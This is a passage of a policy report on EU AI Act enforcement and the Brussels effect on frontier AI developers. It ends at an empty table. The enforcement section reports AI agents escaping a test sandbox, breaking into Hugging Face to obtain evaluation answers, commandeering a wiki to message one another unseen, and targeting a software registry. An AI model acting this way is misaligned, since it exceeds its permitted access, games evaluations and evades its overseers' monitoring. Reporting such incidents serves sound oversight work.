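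The Code's larger change was to let a regulator see companies' work. Previously, a company could decide what to disclose about a model and when. A signatory must now give the AI Office its full reasoning by the time of release, including results it would rather not publish. Fixed deadlines also leave it less freedom to delay reporting an incident until attention has faded. Outside evaluation, previously optional, is now expected, with exceptions.

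The Code also required more than companies' own policies did. According to AI Frontiers, no developer's framework in July 2025 dealt comprehensively with all four of the named risks. Anthropic's did not address manipulation, and Meta's omitted loss of control. The Code also required developers to model how harm might occur and estimate its likelihood and severity, which Papadatos considered a major advance on testing capabilities alone. Some companies had no safety framework, so the Code required much more of them than a change of format.

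### Who decides what is safe enough

The Code's most serious weakness is that developers set their own risk thresholds. A company must define its risk tiers in advance and justify them to the AI Office, which makes them harder to change just before a launch. But the AI Office has no common limit to enforce, so two companies could assess equally dangerous models, reach opposite conclusions and both follow the Code. Papadatos contrasted this with aviation, where the US regulator accepts less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. He also conceded that regulators would struggle to set comparable limits for AI because the methods for managing its risks are still immature, which is a fair defence of the Code as a first attempt.

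*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) finds that the Code requires extensive measures against misuse, while the Act itself contains little on the subject. But it warns that the discretion left to providers and industry's role in writing standards could weaken the constraints on AI agents, systems that pursue complex goals with little human oversight.

The Act also excludes models that a company uses only for research and development before release. Papadatos argued that this gap matters most for loss of control, since a developer may run its riskiest models internally. The Code narrows the gap slightly by requiring the Model Report to disclose whether the company uses the model to build or oversee other models, but a model that the company never releases can still fall outside these rules.

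There is no agreed method for evaluating models. Christoph (2026), in *The EU’s Real AI Leverage*, observed that testing methods were advancing faster than the standards needed to compare their results. The Code requires evaluations to be accurate in the test setting, informative about the real world and reproducible, but it does not prescribe a method or a common reporting format. Two Model Reports may therefore describe tests of the same risk in ways that the AI Office cannot easily compare.

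There are also few qualified evaluators, so the exception for companies that cannot find one could become a common way to avoid outside testing. The AI Evaluator Forum has published a standard, AEF-1, that sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in third-party evaluations. Christoph wanted the Commission to endorse conditions based on AEF-1 and create a quick way to accredit new evaluators.

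Incident reporting has a similar flaw. The Commission has published a template for the reports, but Christoph found that the criteria for a "serious incident" remained partly unspecified. Companies could therefore disagree about whether an event is reportable, in which case a precise deadline would help little.

Researchers at RAND, an American think tank, have proposed an EU task force on evaluation standards. Their criteria include the three qualities the Code already requires, plus portability, meaning that a regulator elsewhere could use the same results. Christoph suggested a common summary stating which model version the evaluators tested, what access they had and which methods they used. Without something like it, a regulator in Ottawa or Singapore could not simply rely on an evaluation prepared for the AI Office, and a developer might have to write a separate safety report for each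 country.

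## How the rules have been enforced since August 2026

The Commission gained its powers over model providers on 2 August 2026 and within about three weeks used the mildest of them, the power to request information. By 6 December it had sent AI companies three rounds of questions but had not announced a model evaluation, a corrective order or a fine. The later questions concerned incidents that summer in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from tests and broke into other organisations' systems. Those incidents raise the question of how far the Act applies to a developer's work before it releases a model.

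### The enforcement ladder

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes three escalating powers, all backed by fines: requesting information, evaluating a model and ordering changes.

| Step | Article | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|---|
| Request information | 91 | Demand technical documentation, Model Reports and other evidence of compliance |
| Evaluate | 92 | Examine the model itself and obtain access to it |
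| Order measures | 93 | Require the provider to correct a breach or reduce a risk |
| Restrict or withdraw | 93 | In serious cases, have the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| Fine | 101 | Impose up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Commission can fine a company for giving an incomplete or misleading answer to a request for information, without going through every enforcement step first. Fining a company that doesn't answer takes longer. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission can send a second request, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that one too.

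The €15 million figure matters only for companies with turnover below €500 million, because above that level 3% of turnover is higher. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported revenue of about $350 billion for 2024. 3% of that is about $10.5 billion, assuming the Commission counts the whole group's turnover.

Actual fines would probably be much lower than the maximum. In July 2026 the Commission announced a fine of €890 million, well under 1% of Alphabet's revenue, against Google under a different law, the Digital Markets Act. For a company of that size, an order to withdraw a model from the European market could cost more than a fine.

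### The first requests

Reports disagree about when the AI Office sent its first requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu, gives 29 August, and *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), from the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web, gives 1 September. The two later dates are when the Commission publicly confirmed the requests. Mätzler's date is the most credible, because his law firm represents model providers in the EU and Euractiv reported on 26 August that the requests had gone out that week.

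The Commission sent questions about safety to some developers of the most advanced models, and questions about copyright to more than 30 companies. Later reports often merged the two sets, and headlines about Brussels writing to 30 AI labs over safety overstate what happened. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Euractiv that some providers had received no safety questions because the Commission was already in close contact with them. She did not name the recipients. Huxiu lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among them, but says that the Commission published no full list.

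On safety, the Commission asked how developers protect their models and physical infrastructure against model theft, whether by people or by an AI system. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, how they handle safety recommendations from outside the company, and how they monitor a model's use after release. These questions closely follow the Code of Practice. They also concern practices that a company shares across all its markets, since it has only one set of weights to guard. A satisfactory answer may therefore require changes that benefit users outside Europe.

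On copyright, at least, the Commission started with the least cooperative companies, sending questions to those that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal enquiries.

The letters were titled "Simple request for information", which Mätzler considers misleading. They were written on the assumption that providers had already worked out whether their models posed systemic risk, drafted their documentation, and either signed the Code or found another way to comply. Providers of systemic-risk models had to answer extra questions about Article 55.

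Outsiders can also prompt a case. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes three channels the Commission opened when its enforcement powers took effect. Anyone can complain about a suspected breach, companies that build on a model can complain about its provider, and people who work with a provider can report it confidentially. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99*, national authorities can also ask the Commission to act, and the scientific panel can alert the AI Office to a risk.

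### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes what happened when OpenAI measured how well agents built on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful model it had not released, could carry out cyberattacks. For the evaluation, OpenAI had turned off the filters that block dangerous cyber activity in its products and had confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access. The agents escaped through a previously unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face to obtain the answers to the evaluation, apparently without any human instruction to do so.

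The direct damage was limited. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) records a security breach but no theft of customer data. Anthropic later disclosed that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company blog post, Yicai reported. He urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* confirms that OpenAI also notified the AI Office. Both accounts can be true if the notification came no earlier than the blog post. Either way, the AI Office was relying on the developer's own account, as Digital SME Alliance's *After an AI Broke into Hugging Face* points out. The alliance, which represents smaller European technology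 companies, notes, however, that Hugging Face had detected the intrusion independently.

### Testing before release

The breach tested the Act's exemption for research and development before release. Huxiu finds the same limit in the Act's definition of a "provider" as someone who places a model on the market. Under a literal reading of that definition, a developer has no duties for a model it has never released.

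However, the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how this exception applies when a model escapes a supposedly contained environment and affects real systems. OpenAI could argue that its test still counts as closed because it was designed that way. The Commission could answer that a test that reaches another company's live systems is taking place in the real world, whatever the developer intended. The second reading fits the purpose of the exception better, since real-world tests can harm people who never agreed to take part, but no court has ruled on this.

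OpenAI's duties are harder to determine because the breach involved two models, one of them unreleased. The Digital SME Alliance argues that OpenAI had duties because GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale in Europe. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* (Küsters) concludes that the breach probably falls outside the reporting rules because of the exemption for testing before release. OpenAI has said that the unreleased model was chiefly responsible, which supports that conclusion. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report this incident but that developers may not have to report future ones.

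If the Digital SME Alliance is right, the Act covered the breach partly by luck, because the same attack might have triggered no duty if OpenAI had tested only the unreleased model.

The Commission may have a way around the exemption. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported that people familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The duty to assess risks that arise during development gives this argument some support, but only if the Act covers the model. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers disputed whether the Act applies to the incidents.

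If the Commission's argument succeeds, European law will govern how American companies contain models in their own laboratories. If it fails, EU lawmakers may have to amend the Act to cover such tests, an option that MLex says lawmakers and legal experts were already discussing in September. Arnold and Llerena found the same gap in American state laws, which arguably did not require OpenAI to report the breach either.

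### What counts as a serious incident

Two more OpenAI incidents became public in September and exposed a problem with the reporting duty. In the first, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months in the spring and used it to pass messages to one another, producing about 18,000 posts. In the second, which outside researchers made public on 11 September, agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. The researchers said the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the rest.

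A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had not filed a formal report on RubyGems. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident either, but The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, drawing on Reuters, quotes the Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirming that it had. Regnier's statement is the better evidence, but he would not give the filing date, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI reported "without undue delay", as Article 55 requires.

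The threshold for a "serious incident" is unclear, so companies can read the duty narrowly. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be doing so, since the Hugging Face incident was the gravest of its known incidents. The wiki agents stole nothing and caused no measurable damage, so none of the Code's deadlines clearly applied to them. But agents coordinating on someone else's website, unnoticed for weeks, are an early warning that a regulator would want to hear about.

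A company also cannot report what it has not noticed. Outside researchers found the wiki posts, which neither OpenAI's monitoring nor the AI Office had caught. The new complaint and whistleblower channels are therefore important, because they give the AI Office a source of information other than the developer.

Regnier warned companies that incident reports are "not just a tick-box" and must describe precisely the measures the companies plan to take. OpenAI announced an internal framework for reporting such behaviour faster. The Commission said it was in contact with OpenAI and other leading developers about planned changes to their alignment and control methods.

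### From follow-up questions to a possible investigation

By 9 October the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's attacks, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described this as an investigation. The AI Office had found that the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report. The Commission wanted more detail on the breaches and on whether they had affected any EU-based organisations.

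In November the Commission sent both companies further questions, according to a report by the news outlet Rapporteur summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. This question matters beyond any single incident because many safety measures, including the Code's requirement to monitor models after release, assume that a developer can see what its models are doing.

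On 4 December Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Stanciuc's summary, the investigations could open that month or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, and the Commission had not committed to going further. Both accounts can be true because officials can prepare a case before the Commission decides to open it.

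Even without a fine, the replies could be useful outside Europe. The Act keeps them confidential, but Article 78(5) lets the Commission share such information with other countries that have signed confidentiality agreements. Arnold and Llerena want the United States to use this provision, because the AI Office may learn things about American developers that American officials do not know.

### Staff and access to models

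A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 staff at the end of July 2026. Its AI safety team had 38 and its regulation and compliance team had 34. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the evaluation unit at 36, and Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk, estimated that only about 35 people worked on enforcement. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the whole office, an increase of about a quarter, but they depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

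Whether this is enough depends on how many companies the AI Office has to oversee. If the Code's safety chapter applies to five to 15 providers, as its drafters assumed, the safety team has roughly three to eight people per provider. That is enough to read Model Reports and ask informed questions, but probably not to repeat many tests. Touzet concluded that the office should focus on the few companies building the most capable models. The office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing and evaluation.

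Expertise is of limited use without access to the models, and in spring 2026 access depended on developers' goodwill. Anthropic had restricted the release of Mythos, a model with advanced cyberattack capabilities. OpenAI offered the EU access to its own cybersecurity model in May, according to iTnews' *EU says OpenAI offers to open access to cyber security model*. Anthropic declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency about Mythos, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Regnier said then that the Commission would make sure it received access "if needed" once its powers began.

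Since August the AI Office has been able to demand that access under Article 92. In December it said it had only sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information, which suggests that it had not used this power against either company, though Anthropic may have granted access voluntarily. A formal evaluation would show whether the AI Office can check a frontier developer's claims for itself, which correspondence cannot establish.

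### Criticism and the Commission's replies

Most critics accept the rules and want the Commission to enforce them more firmly. Shortly before its enforcement powers began, researchers and civil-society groups including SaferAI urged it to use them "with confidence and resolve". Touzet told Soares that the first three to six months would probably shape enforcement for years. She suggested starting with cyber risks, but warned against neglecting biological risks and loss of control just because there had been no visible warning. The Digital SME Alliance complained that Europe had stayed silent about the Hugging Face breach.

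In November, three AI policy groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, went further in an open letter written with two members of the European Parliament, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. According to Uuk, they asked EU leaders to ensure that the Commission follows its requests with every further step the Act allows, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They wanted the EU to be able to verify those declarations, for example on computing power and test results, and backed a Canadian proposal for an international board.

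The demand for verification is the stronger of the two. Fines based on companies' own answers would punish candid companies and spare less candid ones. Outsiders had to uncover the September incidents, which shows how much a company's account can omit even when the company is in regular contact with the regulator.

The Commission has defended a more gradual approach. An official told Soares in July that the AI Office intended to keep up a "constructive dialogue" with providers. Virkkunen was firmer at a summit in Dublin in October, saying that AI must remain under human control and that the Commission stood ready to take "all necessary steps" to make companies follow the Act. Dialogue is practical for a small office that needs developers' technical help, and it gives companies time to fix problems before anyone rules on a disputed exemption.

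Escalation also carries a political risk. After the Google fine in July, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". OpenAI and Anthropic are both American, so a penalty against either could bring a similar response. But if the Commission appears to hold back to avoid one, foreign companies will have less reason to treat the Code as binding. Lawfare argued that the AI Office's first choices would also affect whether regulators elsewhere take the European model seriously. Touzet estimates that the formative period ends in early February 2027, so a decision on OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January would fall within it.

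## Whether developers apply European requirements worldwide

The AI Office can question a developer about any model it sells in Europe, but most of that developer's users live elsewhere. They benefit only if the company applies its European practices in other markets, as Bradford's de facto Brussels effect predicts. Frontier developers seem to do this in part. Changes they make to the model or to their own security affect every user, but they can choose to report to EU regulators alone. Several practices that appear to result from EU rules began before the EU required them.

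### The dispute over divisibility

Researchers disagree about whether AI meets Bradford's condition of non-divisibility, and Schwab and colleagues summarise the two main positions.

In *The Window Is Closing for the EU AI Act to Have a Brussels Effect* (April 2026), Joel Christoph of the Harvard Kennedy School gives reasons to doubt that developers will apply European requirements worldwide. To obey the GDPR, companies rebuilt the systems that store and process personal data, so a weaker parallel system for other markets would only have added cost. An AI developer, by contrast, can ship the same model everywhere and vary the paperwork, with full risk assessments for European customers and minimal disclosures for everyone else. This adds little cost because the developer has already paid for the model, which is the expensive part.

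Iradukunda drew the opposite conclusion in *Leveraging the EU AI Code of Practice for Global South AI Safety* (October 2025), written for the ILINA Program, a Kenyan research programme on AI safety. Iradukunda argues that the Code's safety measures all apply to the model rather than to the products built with it, so a company that wanted looser safety elsewhere would have to customise the model for each market. The cost of doing so would make the Code the global baseline for its signatories, on this account.

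Christoph and Iradukunda disagree less than they seem to. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models because safety duties may eventually require changes to the model itself, though he thinks EU requirements will shape practice only if the EU specifies them early enough. Iradukunda's claim covers only companies that signed the Code. They disagree about how much of the Code concerns the model itself, and Iradukunda overstates this. A company has one set of weights to protect, and a test result holds for the same model in any country. But output filters and access limits are separate from the weights, so a company can apply them in some countries and not others, and it submits its Model Report only to an office in Brussels.

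Delay could also lead to separate regimes. Christoph warns that while official guidance stays vague, companies build interim compliance packages around their own reading of the rules, and these become established systems that are costly to unify later. In February 2026, he had imagined a compliance team choosing between a package for Europe alone and one that other regulators could also use. He expected the reusable package to appeal most to countries that import AI, since countries building their own industry may prefer domestic evaluation even if it costs more.

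Other commentators have mostly offered predictions. AI Frontiers suggested that global companies might find one process easier than several. The Brussels Times opinion article *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* argues that separate governance systems may prove too complex and legally risky, which would make the strictest law the safest benchmark. *Is there still a Brussels effect for artificial intelligence* (2025), however, finds the effect less apparent for AI than it was for e-commerce and social media.

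### When one standard is cheaper than two

The company's choice comes down to two costs. Let D be the yearly cost of running a separate, looser standard outside Europe. Let X be the yearly cost of extending the European standard to those markets, including any sales the company loses there by being stricter than its rivals. The company keeps one standard when

D > X

The cost of complying inside Europe does not appear, because the company pays it either way. It matters for whether to sell in Europe at all. If E is that cost and G is the profit the company would make in Europe before paying it, the company enters the market only when

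G > E + the smaller of D and X

The figures below are invented, in millions of euros a year.

| Practice | D: running two standards | X: extending the European one | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving regulators a full Model Report | 0.3 | 2 | Two standards |
| Testing the model, with one launch date everywhere | 1 | 0.1 | One standard |
| Training the model to refuse dangerous requests | 40 | 5 | One standard |
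| Filtering output outside the model | 0.2 | 3 | Two standards |

Sending the full report to other governments creates more legal work and reveals the company's secrets to more officials, whereas a short version takes little work to write. A developer doesn't need to repeat the tests for Brazil if it releases the same model there. A second model without the refusals would need its own training, testing and servers, while a filter is little more than a setting.

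If the company had to treat all four practices the same way, keeping a separate standard for Europe would cost 41.5 and applying one standard worldwide would cost 10.1, so it would extend the whole package. If it can decide on each practice separately, it pays only 5.6 and keeps the report and the filter for Europe. This may be why Christoph and Iradukunda disagree, since whether the Code looks divisible depends on whether its practices are considered together or separately. The Act does not require companies to treat the Code as a package outside Europe.

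The results also depend on timing and technology. Suppose the company could launch four weeks earlier outside Europe by completing its tests only for the European release. If delaying the launch everywhere cost 30 in lost sales, X for testing would rise from 0.1 to about 30, and the company would stagger its launches. Similarly, if engineers could produce a regional variant of the model for 4 instead of 40, refusal training would become divisible too. For now, the higher figure is realistic, at least in direction. *The EU AI Act*, a September 2026 briefing by the law firm Slaughter and May, says that serving different models in different places often takes a prohibitive amount of computing power.

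Publication is a special case because a web page is hard to confine to one market. OpenAI publishes summaries of its training data to meet its duty under Article 53, and readers outside the EU can open them as easily as readers inside it. Developers therefore extend the public part of European compliance worldwide with almost no extra effort, but most of what the Code requires is confidential.

### Who signed the Code

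In August 2025, Crum thought it was too soon to test the Brussels effect on AI empirically. Some evidence of how developers behave is now available. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists 21 full signatories and one partial signatory.

| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed all three chapters | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Mistral AI, Cohere, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, ServiceNow, WRITER, Pleias, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Domyn, Dweve, Almawave, Bria AI, Open Hippo, AI Studio Delta |
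| Signed the Safety and Security chapter only | xAI |
| Declined to sign | Meta |
| Not on the list | Large Chinese developers, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI |

Most of these companies are far from the frontier. Even the models of Mistral and Cohere, two of the better-known ones, fall below the computing threshold that California uses to define a frontier model, according to Schwab and colleagues. The signatures of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI matter most for frontier safety.

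xAI accepted the chapter with the heaviest safety duties and refused the ones on transparency and copyright, where it must show compliance by other means. So its objections did not extend to the part of the Code that matters here.

Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) points out that Meta's refusal to sign the Code did not change its legal duties. Slaughter and May suggests that a company might hesitate to sign because the Code seems to go further than the AI Act in many areas, yet signing does not guarantee compliance with the Act. The firm also sees pressure to sign from the AI Office and from competitors that have signed. Even so, METR still listed Meta as declining to sign in July 2026.

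The signatories' positions have barely changed either. The European Commission's list once included Accexible and no longer does, but the large developers are still on it.

The absence of Chinese companies from the Code's signatories clearly limits Iradukunda's argument. A Chinese company that places a model on the EU market must obey the Act, but it has not promised to follow the Code's detailed procedures in Europe, let alone at home. If the Code is a global baseline, it is one only for most of the leading American developers and some smaller firms.

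### Safety frameworks before and after

The leading developers' safety frameworks are older than the European rules. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The AI Act came into force in August 2024, and the Code appeared almost a year later. The frameworks' existence is therefore poor evidence of European influence, and changes to their content are a better guide, particularly changes on harmful manipulation, which the Code lists as a risk and which companies had tended to neglect.

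Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, two months after the final Code. It set a capability threshold for models that could be misused to change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. The framework applies to the model, with no separate version for Europeans. This is consistent with a Brussels effect, but the timing alone is not enough to establish that the Code was the reason.

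OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion from the risks its framework tracks in April 2025, while the experts were still drafting the Code. It left persuasion to other policies, such as its rules on how customers may use its models. Three months later, the final Code obliged signatories to assess manipulation. OpenAI signed, but it could assess manipulation in its confidential reports to the AI Office without restoring the risk to its public framework. Its European and global documents would then differ, which would be Christoph's split in practice.

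OpenAI and Anthropic also loosened their general promises. In 2025 OpenAI revised its promises to allow itself to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop training more capable models whenever its safeguards fell short, arguing that pausing would achieve little while other companies carried on.

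The Code partly limits the effect of such changes. Signatories must still hold back a model if they find its risk unacceptable, whatever their competitors do. Since the model is the same everywhere, a developer that could not release it in Europe would at least have to explain why it was selling it elsewhere. But each company decides what counts as unacceptable, so a looser framework can also loosen the European assessment.

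### The Seoul commitments as a rival explanation

Developers had already promised governments, outside any EU procedure, that they would follow many of these practices. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define the point at which a severe risk would become intolerable. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that point. The signatories included Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI.

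Meta offers the best test of whether the Seoul commitments or European law led developers to publish safety frameworks, because it joined the commitments but refused to sign the Code. It published its framework in February 2025, five months before the Code came out and days before the Paris summit, which was the deadline set in Seoul. That deadline explains the framework much better than European law does. Zhipu AI also signed in Seoul but is not on the Commission's list of Code signatories, which suggests that voluntary commitments could reach companies that the Code has not.

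The two causes are partly connected. EU negotiators agreed on rules for general-purpose models in December 2023, five months before the Seoul summit, so companies knew that binding duties were coming when they made their voluntary promises. Some may have signed partly to shape those duties or to show that they were unnecessary. The published frameworks do not show how much this mattered.

The Seoul commitments are also less specific about how companies must carry out their promises. In a July 2025 policy brief, the European think tank interface contrasted these voluntary commitments with the EU's Code, which is tied to enforceable law. The Seoul text set no deadline for reporting a stolen model and gave no regulator the right to read a company's full reasoning. A developer that reports thefts by a deadline and shows a regulator its full reasoning is probably responding to the EU, but it does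 so to satisfy the EU, and these practices are the easiest to confine to Europe.

European influence is hardest to identify in the practices that developers apply worldwide, which is where it would matter most. Developers may have adopted risk thresholds and published frameworks because of earlier promises, and since January 2026 California has also required large developers to publish their frameworks. To isolate the effect of EU rules, one would need to find a practice that developers had not already promised, that the EU then required, and that a company extended to the rest of the world.

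### A watermark for everyone

Anthropic's text watermark is the closest example of a developer applying a European requirement worldwide, although the requirement is separate from the AI Act's frontier safety rules. Article 50 of the Act requires providers to mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it. Anthropic promises in *How Claude marks AI-generated content* that new Claude models will do so "wherever Claude is offered, worldwide".

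Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes how the company marks Claude's text. A language model writes by choosing each next word from a list of likely candidates, usually with a random number when several would do. Anthropic instead uses a secret key and the few preceding words to make that choice. Readers don't notice the difference, but someone with the key can check whether the words match the choices Claude would have made with it, and so estimate the probability that Claude was involved. The check works badly on short passages and on text with few free choices, such as most computer code.

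Anthropic says it is adding the watermark to comply with the AI Act, and is doing so globally because it lacks "a durable way to scope it by region". It also says it will keep evaluating other approaches. In the terms used above, D exceeds X today, but the company is looking for ways to reduce D.

Slaughter and May calls the decision perhaps the most significant sign of a Brussels effect among providers, but suspects it may have more to do with saving computing power than with exporting a standard. That explanation is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's description, because a method that changes how Claude samples words shouldn't need a second model. The Act's reach may be a bigger obstacle to limiting the marking to Europe. It covers providers outside the EU when people use an AI system's output inside it, and Slaughter and May points out that one piece of content shared on social media could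 be enough. The Commission's guidelines say that incidental or unforeseeable use should not trigger the duties on its own, but don't make clear what a provider must do to qualify for this exception. A company that can't tell which text will be used in the EU therefore has good reason to mark all of it.

Extending the rule worldwide can put off customers. Slaughter and May reports that developers are angry about a technique that affects Claude's choice of words, even slightly. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that a press office using Claude to tidy or translate its own text could end up with an AI mark on the document. Anthropic replies that proofreading leaves little for the watermark to attach to, but confirms that translations will carry one. If enough customers object, a regional version becomes more attractive.

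The EU rule changed Anthropic's worldwide practice, but other companies have responded differently to the same article. OpenAI's marking focuses on images and audio rather than text, Axios reports. Google's SynthID covers text, images, audio and video, according to the United Nations University, but Google DeepMind published the text method in 2024, well before the duty applied.

CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, notes that a very similar Californian law took effect on the same day, 2 August 2026, and may be a second cause. However, the version California passed in 2024 dealt with images, video and audio, so it could help explain the labels Claude attaches to image files but is a weak explanation for the text watermark.

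The case shows that an American frontier developer will apply a European rule to all its users, and say so, when it is difficult to separate European users from the rest. It is weaker evidence about rules on severe risks, because a company can control who receives a report on biological weapons risk but not where watermarked text goes.

### Products held back from Europe

A company can also avoid choosing between a single worldwide standard and a separate European one by keeping its product out of Europe or releasing it there later. European rules then change nothing for users elsewhere, and Europeans get the product late or not at all.

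The FII Institute (2026), a Saudi foundation, claims in an opinion article that worries about regulation led the biggest open-source developer to keep releases out of the EU in 2024 and 2025. The article does not name the developer, but Meta fits the description. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold its coming multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. Its main dispute at the time was over training on Europeans' data, which the GDPR governs. The AI Act's duties on AI models did not apply until August 2025, so they cannot have been the immediate cause of the 2024 decision.

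The FII Institute also cites a survey of more than 1,000 technology firms. Nearly 60% of developers in the EU and UK reported launch delays, a third had removed features to comply, and 60% reported delayed access to frontier models. These effects are hard to attribute to the AI Act because the UK is outside the EU and has no equivalent law, and companies in both places also deal with privacy and competition rules. The survey suggests that delays are common, but it doesn't show how many frontier models arrived late because of safety duties.

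Slaughter and May expects the problem to continue because some providers, unsure where an output will end up, could delay or withhold features in Europe. A staggered launch is probably more of a concern for the frontier safety norm than a complete withdrawal, because when a developer releases a model first in America, users there get a version that has not yet completed its European checks.

### What companies asked for, and how they used the retreat

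The most prominent call for delay came mostly from companies that buy AI. In a letter, 46 chief executives asked for a two-year pause that would have covered the duties on general-purpose models, AI Frontiers reported. Verdict lists the heads of Airbus and BNP Paribas among those calling for a pause. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, also signed the letter, and Mistral then signed the Code, so asking for a delay evidently did not stop a company from preparing to comply.

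The EU mainly eased the rules for high-risk systems and kept the duties for AI models on schedule, so frontier developers gained little they could cite as a reason to do less. None appears to have cited the Omnibus when weakening a safety commitment. OpenAI revised its commitments in April 2025, seven months before the Commission proposed the Omnibus. Anthropic changed its policy three months after the proposal, but it blamed competition and slow progress on safety law in Washington. It also mentioned governments' growing emphasis on competitiveness, which is true of the EU as well, so the European retreat may have contributed to the general mood.

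By September 2026 some developers were asking for tougher checks than those in the AI Act, which mostly leaves testing to the developer. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed a standards body, overseen by the US government, to test frontier models before release, according to Slaughter and May. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had suggested that authorities should be able to block or reverse the release of a model that failed such tests. Slaughter and May sees a risk that if such a framework is adopted elsewhere, the AI Act will end up "downstream" of it, with European regulators reading the results of tests that someone else designed.

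## How American lawmakers and officials responded

Most of the leading frontier developers are American, so American law is the most likely alternative to European rules as an explanation for what they do. By mid-2026, California, New York and Illinois had passed laws on frontier models. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes these laws as centring on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The Code of Practice could be described the same way. The resemblance comes partly from European influence, but more from American sources and what developers were already doing. Federal officials mostly pushed against European rules until 2026, when the White House began asking developers for safety measures of its own.

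### Three sets of rules

California state senator Scott Wiener's 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to keep the ability to shut down a dangerous model and barred them from releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk. Experts told the Washington think tank CSIS that even staunch European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome, according to its paper *Toward a Federal Framework*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and commissioned an expert report. In September 2025 he signed Wiener's much narrower SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026.

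New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it, and signed the final version on 27 March 2026.

The table draws on METR's summary of the rules, the enacted text in California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) and, for New York's penalties, Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*.

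| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act as amended | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
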